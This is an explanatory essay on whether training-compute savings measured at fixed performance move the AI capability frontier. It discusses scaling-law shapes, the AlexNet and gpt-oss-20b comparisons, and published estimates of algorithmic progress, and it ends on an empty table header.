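# Do compute-efficiency gains measured at fixed performance extend the AI capability frontier?

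## What is a compute-efficiency gain, and what is the capability frontier?

AI models improve partly because developers train them with more computation and partly because developers learn to use computation more efficiently. A compute-efficiency gain measures the second kind of improvement as the factor by which a new training method cuts the computation needed to match an older method's result. The capability frontier is the best performance of any existing system. If a new method matches last year's best model with a tenth of the computation, then using that method with as much computation as last year's model used will sometimes, but not always, produce a better model than any that exists. Many forecasts of AI progress assume that it will.

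Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) quotes Epoch AI's estimates of 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-2 and 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for its GPT-4.

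Everything else that goes into training a model is its recipe: the network's architecture, the optimizer that adjusts the network, the data and the training procedure. Switching language models from the LSTM, an older kind of network, to the Transformer was a change of recipe, and so is removing low-quality web pages before training. Researchers often call improvements to the recipe "algorithmic progress". According to an essay in Epoch AI's newsletter, that name is probably a misnomer, because better data may account for most of the gains.

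Performance can be measured by pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of training a language model, in which it learns to predict the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model does this on text it has not seen. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the piece that came next, averaged over the whole text. A model that always gave the right piece a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it a probability of one quarter would have a loss of 1.39, so lower is better. This loss is also called log-perplexity. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposes it as a measure that developers could share. OpenAI has published its own figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on one fixed sample of its own code (Cotra and Denain,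 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*).

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. In ImageNet, the task is to name what a photograph shows, and "top-5 accuracy" is the share of photographs for which the right name is among the model's five best guesses. Benchmarks come closer than loss to measuring what people want from a model, but equal gains in score are not always equally impressive. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) points out that going from 94.99% to 99.99% accuracy is much more impressive than going from 89% to 94%. Composite scales such as the Epoch Capabilities Index combine many benchmark scores into one number. The frontier also depends on which measure is used, since the model with the lowest loss may not have the best benchmark scores.

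### Two readings of one graph

A recipe's scaling curve shows how the performance of models trained with it changes with training compute. The curve is drawn through results at several compute budgets, with each step to the right representing ten times more compute. In an invented example, an old recipe scores 40 on a benchmark with 10²³ FLOP, 50 with 10²⁴ and 60 with 10²⁵. A new recipe then scores 50 with only 10²³.

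The horizontal gap between the curves at a score of 50 shows that the new recipe matches the old one with a tenth of the compute. The vertical gap at 10²³ FLOP shows that the new recipe scores 50 with the same compute that used to give a score of 40. Epoch AI also draws an efficiency gain as a curve that shifts to the left and is therefore higher at every level of compute.

A compute saving measured at one score does not show how much the new recipe would improve on the best existing model. Suppose that model was trained using the old recipe with 10²⁵ FLOP and scores 60. With the same compute, the new recipe would score 70 if its whole curve were the old curve moved one step left, and if the old curve kept climbing at the same rate past 60. But only the saving at a score of 50 has been measured. The new curve might climb half as steeply and meet the old one at exactly 60. The frontier would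 then not have moved, even though the tenfold saving at 50 was real.

The standard name for the sideways reading is the compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times as much compute the old recipe needs to match the new one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) writes it as a function f(C), such that the new recipe with compute C/f(C) matches the old recipe with C. In the flatter example above, f is 10 when C is 10²⁴ and 1 when C is 10²⁵, so a single published multiplier gives the gain at only one value of C.

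The same unit can measure techniques that save no training compute, such as teaching a finished model to use a web browser. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) estimated how much extra training compute would have produced the same rise in a benchmark score as each technique. For most of the techniques they surveyed, training compute would have had to increase by more than a factor of five.

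Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the compute-equivalent gain over a fixed older recipe. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example. A company trains a model in 2026 with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and its 2025 recipe's scaling curve shows that the older recipe would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to perform as well. The gain is a little over 3, so the new model's effective compute, in 2025 terms, is 10²⁶ FLOP. The idea resembles adjusting dollars for inflation, a comparison OpenAI made in its own summary of the 2020 research.

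Forecasters like effective compute because it combines two trends in one number. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* multiplies the growth of physical compute by the growth of pretraining efficiency to estimate that effective compute rises more than tenfold a year. It then adds the gains developers make after pretraining, and concludes that the best models improve as if physical compute were growing more than thirtyfold a year.

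A claim about the frontier concerns how much the best performance rises, but most measurements track how much less compute is needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, distinguishes the two. Catch-up progress is the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a level that some model has already reached. Anyone with release dates, benchmark scores and estimates of training compute can measure it. Frontier progress is the part of a rise in the best performance that comes from better recipes rather than more compute. Measuring it requires knowing how well the old recipe would have performed with the new compute budget. Usually nobody has run that experiment, and Scher remarks that its result would just be another measurement of catch-up.

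Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, can save a lot of compute without extending the frontier. DistilBERT kept 97% of the capabilities of its teacher, BERT, using 3% of the compute. But Epoch AI notes that a laboratory whose largest runs used 10²⁵ FLOP cannot surpass its own best model this way, however much compute it saves. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* applies this point to competition between laboratories. A laboratory with little compute can copy the innovations of rivals with more compute or train on their models' outputs, but both mainly help it catch up. To have a chance of overtaking them, it has to develop algorithms and improve data faster than they do.

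### The AlexNet measurement

The usual starting point for measuring efficiency gains at fixed performance is the paper by Hernandez and Brown. Their target was 79.1% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, the score of AlexNet, the image classifier that set off the wave of interest in neural networks in 2012. They trained a series of later networks from scratch, mostly using public code, and noted when each one reached the target. They calculated each network's training compute by multiplying the number of operations per image by the number of images in one pass through the data and the number of passes needed to reach the target.

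AlexNet needed about 2.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. GoogLeNet (2014) needed 4.3 times less, ShuffleNet v2 (2018) 25 times less, and EfficientNet-b0 (2019) 44 times less. The compute required halved roughly every 16 months. Moore's law, the historical trend in computer hardware, would have given a factor of 11 over the same period. EfficientNet-b0's 44-fold reduction came from making 22 times fewer passes through the data and using half as much compute per pass.

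The figure depends on the accuracy target chosen. AlexNet came within 0.3 percentage points of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 training passes, and Hernandez and Brown calculate that if training had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold. Epoch AI, which later fitted a statistical model to a hundred vision systems, estimates that the pace found by this method can vary about tenfold between easy and difficult targets. Hernandez and Brown also tried a second target, the accuracy of the later network ResNet-50, and found nearly the same pace, with the compute needed halving every 17 months. That agreement is reassuring, but it covers only two targets.

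Whatever its exact size, the 44-fold figure compares only the training compute needed to reach AlexNet's accuracy. It does not show whether EfficientNet, with further training, would stop at 80% accuracy or reach 99%.

In Hernandez and Brown's experiments, the training schedules originally cut the size of the networks' adjustments in sudden steps, and many networks reached AlexNet's level at exactly the first cut. When Hernandez and Brown smoothed the schedule, the measured efficiency often rose two- to fourfold, with no meaningful difference in final accuracy. By contrast, the network VGG-11 ended up more accurate than AlexNet but needed more compute to reach every level of accuracy along the way.

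The two researchers believed that their 44-fold figure, if anything, understated progress. AlexNet had reached an accuracy that no earlier system had, and older methods might have needed a vast amount of compute to match it. The figure leaves out that advance because it starts with AlexNet and measures only later reductions in compute. They suggested that reaching a capability for the first time might represent an efficiency gain of 100-fold or more. They thought that scaling up DQN, a game-playing method from 2013, until it played Go as well as AlphaGo could have taken 1,000 times as much compute or more. These were informed guesses, since no one had trained the older systems at anything like that scale. OpenAI's summary describes an alternating pattern in which a new capability typically requires a large amount of compute at first, and refinements then reduce the amount needed.

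Even so, the same paper applies a saving measured at fixed performance to the frontier. The compute used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. Hernandez and Brown multiplied this by the 25-fold saving that ShuffleNet v2 had shown at AlexNet's level, and estimated that the effective compute of the largest experiments had grown 7.5 million-fold. Those experiments included systems for playing Go and the video game Dota, which have little to do with labelling photographs. Hernandez and Brown flagged this section as more speculative than the rest.

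### From a saving to a new ability

A measured compute saving leads to a capability that no system has had before only if three conditions hold, and each can fail independently.

The saving has to hold at frontier scale. GPT-4 used nearly eight orders of magnitude more training compute than AlexNet, and a technique that helps at one end of such a range may do little at the other. Davidson imagines a design that improves compute efficiency by a factor of 1.1 at 10²⁰ FLOP and 4 at 10²⁵. Gains can also shrink with scale. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, describing many innovations that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale".

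The saving also has to improve the quantity that people measure at the frontier, whether loss or a benchmark score. A tenfold saving improves performance by as much as ten times more compute would have under the old recipe. That improvement is large if the old recipe's performance still climbs steeply with compute. If ten times the compute would have lifted a score only from 91.0 to 91.2, the saving is still tenfold, but the frontier rises by 0.2 points. Scher notes that returns to compute diminish steeply when performance is measured by loss, but is unsure how strongly they diminish on tasks.

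The improvement must also show up in tasks, which is not guaranteed when the measure is pretraining loss. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, stresses that this loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to solve science problems or write code. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model, about 0.876 compared with 0.902. Yet o3 scored 149 on an index of capability and GPT-4.5 scored 137, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's post. The comparison does not isolate the effect of pretraining loss, since o3 owed much of its score to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5's lower loss may well have helped it, but not enough to put it ahead of o3.

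Forecasts of a software intelligence explosion, a self-sustaining acceleration in which AI improves AI software while hardware stays roughly fixed, depend on whether efficiency gains extend the frontier, because new abilities would have to come almost entirely from better software. Laws that identify powerful models by their training compute depend on it too. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) observes that frontier AI rules around the world largely assume that bigger pretraining runs are the path to greater capability. A fixed compute threshold will miss models that reach known abilities with less compute if efficiency gains only help followers catch up, and it can miss the most capable models if the gains extend the frontier. According to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in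 December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. He said Anthropic now recommends a regulatory threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

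## When does needing less compute for an old result mean a better result from the same compute?

A training recipe that matches an old result with less compute gives a better result from the same compute only if its performance keeps improving when the saved compute is used too. For example, a developer with 10²⁵ FLOP might be able to match last year's model with 10²⁴. Using all 10²⁵ would then produce a better model, though perhaps only slightly better, unless the new recipe's performance levels off at 10²⁴.

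### The gain as a function of compute

Researchers usually fit a recipe's pretraining loss with a formula of this kind:

L(C) = E + k·C^(−b)

Here C is training compute and E is the floor, the loss that would remain even with unlimited compute, because nobody can predict the next word of a text with certainty. The rest, k·C^(−b), is the reducible loss. The exponent b controls how fast it shrinks as compute grows. If b is 0.05, ten times as much compute cuts the reducible loss by about 11%.

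To find the compute-equivalent gain f(C), one looks for the budget at which the new recipe's loss equals the old one's. With E′, k′ and b′ as the new recipe's constants, the condition is

E′ + k′·(C/f(C))^(−b′) = E + k·C^(−b)

Loss in this formula always falls as compute rises. So whenever f(C) is above 1, the new recipe also has the lower loss at C itself. The difficulty is that researchers often measure f at one budget and developers then use the recipe at a much larger one. Four invented pairs of recipes show how far apart the two can be:

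| New recipe compared with the old one | Saving at 10²⁰ FLOP | Saving at 10²³ | Saving at 10²⁶ | Old and new loss at 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel shift | 3× | 3× | 3× | 2.20, 2.17 |
| Steeper curve | 1× | 3.2× | 10× | 2.20, 2.14 |
| Higher floor | 11× | 4× | 1× | 2.20, 2.20 |
| Lower floor | 1× | 83× | 12,000× | 2.50, 2.20 |

Someone who tested all four new recipes at 10²⁰ FLOP would pick the one with the higher floor, even though it gives no improvement at 10²⁶ FLOP. They would see no improvement from the two recipes that help most at 10²⁶ FLOP.

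### Parallel curves

When two recipes have the same floor and exponent, the equation gives f = (k/k′)^(1/b). This doesn't depend on C, so the compute saving is the same at every scale, and the innovation is scale-invariant. At fixed compute, the innovation multiplies the reducible loss by f^(−b). If b = 0.05, a threefold saving multiplies it by 3^(−0.05), or 0.947. Needing two-thirds less compute for the old result therefore means about 5% less reducible loss from the same compute. Halving the reducible loss would take a saving of 2²⁰, roughly a millionfold.

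Fitted exponents are often higher than 0.05. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports 0.093 for small modern Transformers and quotes 0.154 for the Chinchilla scaling law (Hoffmann et al., 2022). With these exponents, a threefold compute saving removes about 10% and 16% of the reducible loss, respectively.

Even then, the improvement gets smaller in absolute terms as models grow. On the Chinchilla curve, where loss approaches a floor of 1.69, a constant threefold saving in compute lowers the loss by about 0.10 at 10²¹ FLOP, 0.034 at 10²⁴ and 0.012 at 10²⁷. An innovation can therefore save the same share of compute at every scale while lowering the frontier model's loss by less and less.

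*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates each model's capability from its scores on many benchmarks and finds that these estimates rise roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute. On such a scale, a threefold compute saving adds as many points at the frontier as it does far below it. So a 5% fall in reducible loss, though a small change in loss, may or may not be a small change in what a model can do.

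### A steeper curve

Now let the new recipe have the same floor but a larger exponent. Solving the equation gives

f(C) = (k/k′)^(1/b′) · C^(1−b/b′)

The saving now grows with compute. With b = 0.05 and b′ = 0.06, the exponent of C is 1 − 5/6, or one-sixth, so every millionfold increase in compute multiplies the saving by ten. If the two recipes are equal at 10²⁰ FLOP, the new one saves a factor of 3.2 at 10²³ and 10 at 10²⁶. Below that point the new recipe does worse. At 10¹⁷ FLOP it needs about three times as much compute as the old one, so a researcher with little compute would probably reject it. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM seems to grow with compute in this way. Epoch AI also reports that some innovations that depend on scale brought little benefit in tests or even hurt performance.

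A tenfold saving at 10²⁶ FLOP means that the new recipe needs only 10²⁵ FLOP to match the old recipe's result at 10²⁶. If the new recipe uses the full 10²⁶, the old one would need about 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP to match it, because the gap between the curves keeps widening. The new model's effective compute, in terms of the old recipe, is therefore 16 times its real compute. A forecaster who multiplied real compute by the measured tenfold saving would underestimate this, and one who had measured the saving at 10²⁰ FLOP would have forecast no gain. Reducible loss still falls by only a modest 13%.

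### Different floors

The new recipe, which has the higher floor in the table, follows L = 1.8 + 8·C^(−0.05), and the old recipe follows L = 1.7 + 10·C^(−0.05). The new recipe reaches a much lower loss at small amounts of compute because its coefficient is 8 rather than 10. That advantage shrinks as compute grows, while its floor stays 0.1 higher, so the curves cross near 10²⁶ FLOP. At 10²⁸ FLOP the gain is 0.27, so a developer who had switched would need almost four times as much compute as one who had not to reach the same loss.

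We don't know whether real recipes have different floors. If the floor reflects only the unpredictability of the text, all recipes tested on the same text share it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* finds a floor close to 1.9 for LSTMs, early Transformers and modern Transformers, which fits this. But a recipe could still level off above that point, for instance because it keeps reusing a limited set of data, and small experiments would have trouble detecting this. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated a floor of 1.69 for their data, while Besiroglu and colleagues got 1.8 when they refitted the same data. This gap is as large as the difference that determines the outcome of the example.

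The opposite case is a new recipe with a lower loss floor. Suppose the old recipe follows L = 2.3 + 4·C^(−0.05), so its loss can never get below 2.3, while the new one follows L = 1.7 + 10·C^(−0.05). Both have a loss of 2.70 at 10²⁰ FLOP. To match the new recipe's loss at 10²² FLOP, the old one would need 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It would need 2 × 10³¹ to match the new recipe at 10²³, and about 10⁴² to match it at 10²⁴. At 10²⁵ the new recipe's loss is 2.26, which the old recipe couldn't reach with any amount of compute.

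Effective compute is undefined below a loss of 2.3, which the old recipe never reaches. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* notes this as an edge case, in which one recipe would informally need "infinite" compute to match the other. A researcher could still publish a true multiplier, such as 83-fold at 10²³, by measuring at a loss the old recipe had reached. That multiplier would leave out the new recipe's results below 2.3, which are the ones that extend the frontier.

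### Savings with no visible improvement

A distilled model's performance tends to level off near that of the model it learned from, so using the spare compute for more training improves it little. The formula above is a poor guide to any method that works by copying, because it assumes that loss keeps falling as compute grows.

A saturated benchmark produces the same picture for a different reason. The model improves, but its score hardly moves. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) fitted the scores of 809 language models on MMLU-Pro, an exam-style test of knowledge and reasoning. They estimated that ten times more training compute multiplies the odds of a right answer by about 2.2. An innovation that gave the same tenfold saving at every scale would thus raise a score of 50% to 69%, but a score of 90% only to 95%,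 and a score of 98% only to 99%. The compute needed to reach 90% would still keep falling at its usual rate. Anyone looking only at this benchmark would conclude that the innovation helps followers but not leaders, even though it may help both.

### gpt-oss-20b and GPT-3

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b, a small model whose weights anyone can download. It is far better than GPT-3, which took about as much compute to train in 2020.

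The comparison uses MMLU, an older multiple-choice exam that covers many academic subjects. In *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), the largest GPT-3 scored 43.9% after seeing up to five sample questions with answers. Three smaller versions of GPT-3 scored about 25%, roughly what guessing among four options would give. Gains among the weakest models therefore don't show up well in MMLU scores, and neither do gains among the strongest. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports 85.3% for gpt-oss-20b.

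*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, puts the model's training compute at 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP. For gpt-oss-20b, OpenAI gives only chip time. Training the larger gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, and training the smaller model took almost ten times fewer. If each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, around 40% of its maximum, 210,000 chip-hours would come to about 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

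The score nearly doubled at the same compute. Epoch AI converted this gain into a compute saving by estimating how much more compute the older GPT models would have needed for the same rise on MMLU. The result was an efficiency gain of two- to fivefold a year, which compounds to between 30-fold and 3,000-fold over five years. The range is wide, even though both models are well documented, mostly because Epoch AI had to guess how the older models' scores would have risen with more compute.

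Better pretraining explains only part of the gain. OpenAI also trained gpt-oss-20b to reason at length before answering, using reinforcement learning techniques similar to those behind its o3 model. GPT-3 had no such training. Longer reasoning helps only modestly on MMLU, raising the score from 80.4% at the lowest setting to 85.3% at the highest, but on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, it raises the score from 37.1% to 91.7% without tools. "The same compute" here refers only to training, and gpt-oss-20b uses much more compute than GPT-3 did to answer each hard question.

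None of this moved the frontier. At release, gpt-oss-20b was weaker than both gpt-oss-120b, which scored 90.0% on MMLU, and o3, which OpenAI had already released. On a version of MMLU in 14 other languages, o3 averaged 88.8% and gpt-oss-20b 75.7%. OpenAI attributes the small model's weaker results on knowledge-heavy questions to its size. The comparison with GPT-3 shows that the 2025 recipe beats the 2020 recipe at 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Two years before gpt-oss-20b, GPT-4 had already used about 70 times that much compute. The comparison doesn't show how far apart the two recipes would be at GPT-4's scale or beyond.

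### Wider access and better performance

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe two effects of efficiency gains, which they argue occur together. The access effect is that reaching a given performance takes less investment over time, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that a given investment yields more performance over time. In their example, a large investor, a medium-sized company and an individual all benefit from the same series of improvements. The large investor is the first to train a model with a new capability. The company gets there later and the individual later still, and by then the large investor has a better model.

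If that is right, falling compute requirements alone never let followers catch up. But the performance effect in this model follows directly from the assumption that better algorithms raise performance at every compute budget. This assumption holds when the old and new curves are parallel. If the new curve is steeper, it holds only above the crossing point, so leaders benefit but the individual may not. If the new recipe has a higher loss floor, the assumption fails at the largest budgets, and the result is a large access effect with no performance effect for the leaders.

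Pilz and colleagues also measure investment in dollars, which combines better algorithms with cheaper hardware. Their conclusion is much safer for hardware. A chip that halves the price of computation lets everyone buy twice as much and move further along the same curve of performance against compute, which improves the leader's performance as long as the curve is still rising. A new algorithm changes the curve itself, so someone has to check how the new curve behaves at the leader's scale.

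An efficiency gain that helps a leader and a follower equally can still narrow the gap between them. With the old recipe from the table, a leader with 10²⁶ FLOP reaches a loss of 2.20 and a follower with 10²⁴ reaches 2.33, a gap of 0.13. After a thousandfold efficiency gain for both, the gap is 0.09. The follower's loss is now 2.15, which beats the leader's previous result, but the follower would need a further hundredfold gain to match the leader's new one. Pilz and colleagues acknowledge that quickly diminishing returns would act much like a ceiling on performance. Their example is programs that read handwritten digits, which passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s. Further efficiency in that field can only help those who are behind. They also point out that in trading or litigation a very small lead can be worth a great deal, because the prize goes to whoever performs better than the opponent.

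### Do the leaders gain as well?

Mertens and colleagues offer the most direct test of this on real models. Using data from October 2022 to March 2025, they explain each model's MMLU-Pro score by its training compute, release period and developer, and attribute the remainder to the individual model. They find that, because of progress shared across the whole field, matching a late-2024 score with early-2023 methods would have taken 7.5 times as much compute.

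The savings were much larger for low scores. The compute needed to reach 15% on MMLU-Pro, after a correction for guessing, fell 50-fold among major developers and about 8,000-fold with small developers included. Training compute at the frontier rose nearly 5,000-fold, and Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of the top models' performance to compute. They calculate that the growth in compute could account for the entire rise in the best score.

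The paper's estimates imply that leaders did benefit meaningfully from better recipes. A 7.5-fold gain roughly doubles the odds of a right answer, which would take a model from 50% to 67% with no extra compute. The gain looks small only next to the effect of 5,000 times more compute. It also disappears from the final comparison partly because GPT-4.5, the top model at the end of the period, was inefficient by OpenAI's standards, which offset some of the shared progress.

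There are two reasons to be cautious about the 80–90% figure. First, the statistical model assumes that shared progress multiplies everyone's compute by the same factor at every scale, so it cannot be used to tell whether frontier models gained more or less than small ones. Second, the compute estimates may be wrong. Llama 2 70B, the top model of the first period, took roughly 8 × 10²³ FLOP. If the factor of 5,000 starts from there, GPT-4.5 took about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or 200 times as much as GPT-4. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement that most of its 2026 models, including some at the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP. If GPT-4.5 used less compute than estimated, better recipes account for more of its score.

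Pilz and colleagues also expected leading developers to keep their best algorithms secret and so pull further ahead. Mertens and colleagues do find big differences between companies. They estimate that Microsoft used compute about 60 times more efficiently than small developers did, and DeepSeek, a Chinese company, 2.3 times. But the companies that trained the largest models were not the most efficient. If anything, companies with larger models tended to be less efficient, though this relationship was not statistically significant.

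Individual models provide some evidence for the performance effect. DeepSeek's V3 matched or beat Meta's Llama 3 405B with about a tenth of the compute. Epoch AI argues that V3's main architectural changes should also help at scales nobody has tried, unlike distillation, which "largely just produces an access effect". That expectation is reasonable, but V3 is evidence of the saving only at the size DeepSeek trained.

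OpenAI's GPT-5 is better evidence, because it came from a leading developer and was stronger than its predecessor. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, so a larger final run cannot explain the improvement. But Epoch AI thinks the total compute behind GPT-5, including experiments, was probably higher than for GPT-4.5, because OpenAI's spending on research and development compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

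## What do the published rates of algorithmic progress measure?

Published estimates of algorithmic progress in language models range from about threefold to about sixtyfold a year. All of them measure how fast the resources needed to reach a fixed level of performance fall. They differ in whether they count the resources for training a model or for running it, in how they measure performance, and in which models they include. Most are mainly estimates of catch-up progress.

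### Fitting a statistical model

The figure people quote most often, about threefold a year, comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024). They collected 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and compared their loss on three standard collections of text. For each model they also recorded the publication date, the amount of training data and the number of parameters, which are the adjustable numbers inside the network. Then they fitted a formula of this kind:

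L = A/(N·e^(gt))^α + B/(D·e^(ht))^β

N is the number of parameters, D the amount of data and t the time in years. The exponents α and β control how fast loss falls as models and datasets grow. The rates g and h describe how much more each parameter and each piece of data count for every year as training recipes improve. Training compute is roughly proportional to N times D, so the compute needed for a given loss falls by a factor of e^(g+h) a year. In the fit, that compute halves every 8.4 months, or falls 2.7-fold a year, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.8-fold to 6-fold.

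The estimate covers pretraining only. Extending the trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a total compute saving of 22,000-fold, a figure forecasters often repeat. Ho and colleagues are wary of it because no comparison in their data shows a saving of even 10,000-fold. In later experiments, most of a total that large came from a couple of changes whose benefits grow with scale.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* fits a simpler formula to benchmark results:

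C = k·ln F + b

C is a model's capability, estimated from its scores on up to 38 benchmarks, and F is its training compute. The slope k is how much capability rises with extra compute, and b is the quality of the recipe. The estimate of k comes from three generations of Meta's Llama models. Within each generation, four models of different sizes share the same recipe. The average slope was 0.168. Among models at the frontier, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

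That result depends heavily on the slope k, which was estimated from twelve models. The Llama 2 models alone give a slope of 0.20 and a fourfold yearly saving, while the Llama 3.1 models give 0.12 and a twentyfold saving. Estimating the slope from all models at once, regardless of recipe, lowered the saving to 2.7-fold. An ordinary regression on compute and release date gave twentyfold. Newer models usually have both better recipes and more compute, so these data provide little evidence about how much each contributes.

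The same model estimates that better recipes add about 0.3 units of capability a year at fixed compute, which is closer to the quantity needed to forecast the frontier. The frontier as a whole rose by 0.55 units a year, roughly the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. Fivefold yearly growth in training compute would add 0.168 × ln 5, or 0.27 units, so on these numbers recipes and compute contributed about equally. The recipe estimate is also less sensitive to the assumed slope than the compute saving is. Using Llama 3.1's slope instead of Llama 2's raises the estimate from 0.26 to 0.40, while the saving goes from fourfold to twentyfold. But the calculation assumes that every recipe has the same slope, and there wasn't enough data to check whether recipes improve faster at large scale than at small.

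### Differences between laboratories

The formula that Ho and colleagues fitted assumes that all developers in a given year are equally good, but they aren't. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, shows how this can bias the estimate in either direction. Developers learn from small experiments how good their recipe is, then decide how much data to train on. If those with better recipes also use more data, the regression attributes gains from the recipe to the data and understates progress. If those with better recipes use less data because they need less, the regression underestimates the effect of data and overstates progress. In Whitfill's simulations, a true rate of 45% a year is estimated as 16.5% when the correlation between recipe quality and data is 0.5, and as 93% when it is −0.5.

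Whitfill suspects that the published rate of progress is overstated. Ho and colleagues estimated the exponent β at about 0.04, but experiments that hold the recipe fixed put it at about 0.37. Since the rate is calculated by dividing by this exponent, it could be nine times too high. This is a compounding growth rate, so if the error applied to the whole threefold figure, the true annual gain would be a factor of the ninth root of 3, or about 13%.

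I would be a mistake to adopt 13% on this basis.

Whitfill calls the ninefold figure a first pass, and Ho and colleagues attribute the gap between the exponents to the sizes of the models in their dataset. Mertens and colleagues allowed efficiency to differ between developers and found a shared gain of 7.5-fold, which again comes to roughly threefold a year, although they measured benchmark scores rather than loss. As a remedy, Whitfill prefers experiments in which researchers assign the compute or the recipe themselves.

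### Fitting a line through the cheapest models

The other common method doesn't use a formula linking performance to compute. Scher took Epoch AI's estimates of training compute and scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, for models released from 2023 to 2025. For each score level (5 points, 10 points and so on), he picked out each model that reached the level with less compute than any earlier model had. He then drew a line through those models on a plot of compute, on a logarithmic scale, against release date. The slope of the line gives the yearly saving in compute at that level.

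The median saving was 16-fold a year. The average, weighted by how much Scher trusted each level, was 57-fold, which he rounds to 60. Seven of the twelve levels gave savings between 8-fold and 26-fold, but the 50-point level gave 2-fold and the 45-point level gave 30,000-fold. Leaving out the 45-point level would cut the weighted average to about 25-fold. Scher's overall estimate is 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

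Each line is fitted to a handful of models, often released only months apart, so one unusual model can change its slope a lot. xAI's Grok 3 was the first model in the dataset to reach 45 points. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed about a week later with far less compute, by Epoch AI's estimate, but training recipes had not improved that much in a week. Similarly, GPT-5 roughly matched Grok 4 with a fifth of the compute a month after Grok 4's release, which would compound to 5¹², or about 240 million-fold, over a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also fits lines and gets a median of tenfold, with a range from 2-fold to 400-fold. Its researchers trust their statistical model more. Scher disagrees because the statistical model's slope is estimated from only twelve AI models.

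A commenter on Scher's post objected that Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B drove the result. The commenter argued that their developers had made up for weak recipes with enormous amounts of compute, so the models could later be matched with unusually little. Scher replied that Llama 3.1 405B starts the line at only one level and isn't the most influential model even there. Levels that involve neither model still gave estimates of 16-fold to 26-fold. When he removed both models, the weighted average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. The commenter accepted this but still thought the method overstated progress, partly because developers increasingly tune their models to do well on benchmarks. For the following year's saving at one level, Scher forecast 20-fold and the commenter about 13-fold.

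Reasoning models raise a further problem. Scher checked his result against two Alibaba models. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, beat it in reasoning mode with roughly a tenth of the training compute, a reduction of about fortyfold a year. But the newer model writes so much more before answering that it costs more to run.

### The falling price of an answer

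Separate studies measure the cost of running models. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill fell 13-fold a year. In their example, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, an exam in PhD-level science, for 30 cents a question in January 2025. Under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, puts that drop at roughly 725-fold, or about 80-fold a year, which is much faster than the 13-fold average.

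Prices can fall without better training recipes, for example because chips get cheaper or profit margins shrink. A developer can also train a small model for longer, which uses more training compute but makes each answer cheaper. Prices per token, the unit of text that companies charge for, can mislead because models differ in how many tokens they use. Epoch AI earlier found that per-token prices at a fixed score fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) accounts for the number of tokens and finds a fall of 5-fold to 10-fold a year. After limiting the comparison to open models and removing the effect of cheaper hardware, it attributes about threefold a year to algorithms.

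| Estimate | What stays fixed | Models | Yearly saving |
|---|---|---|---|
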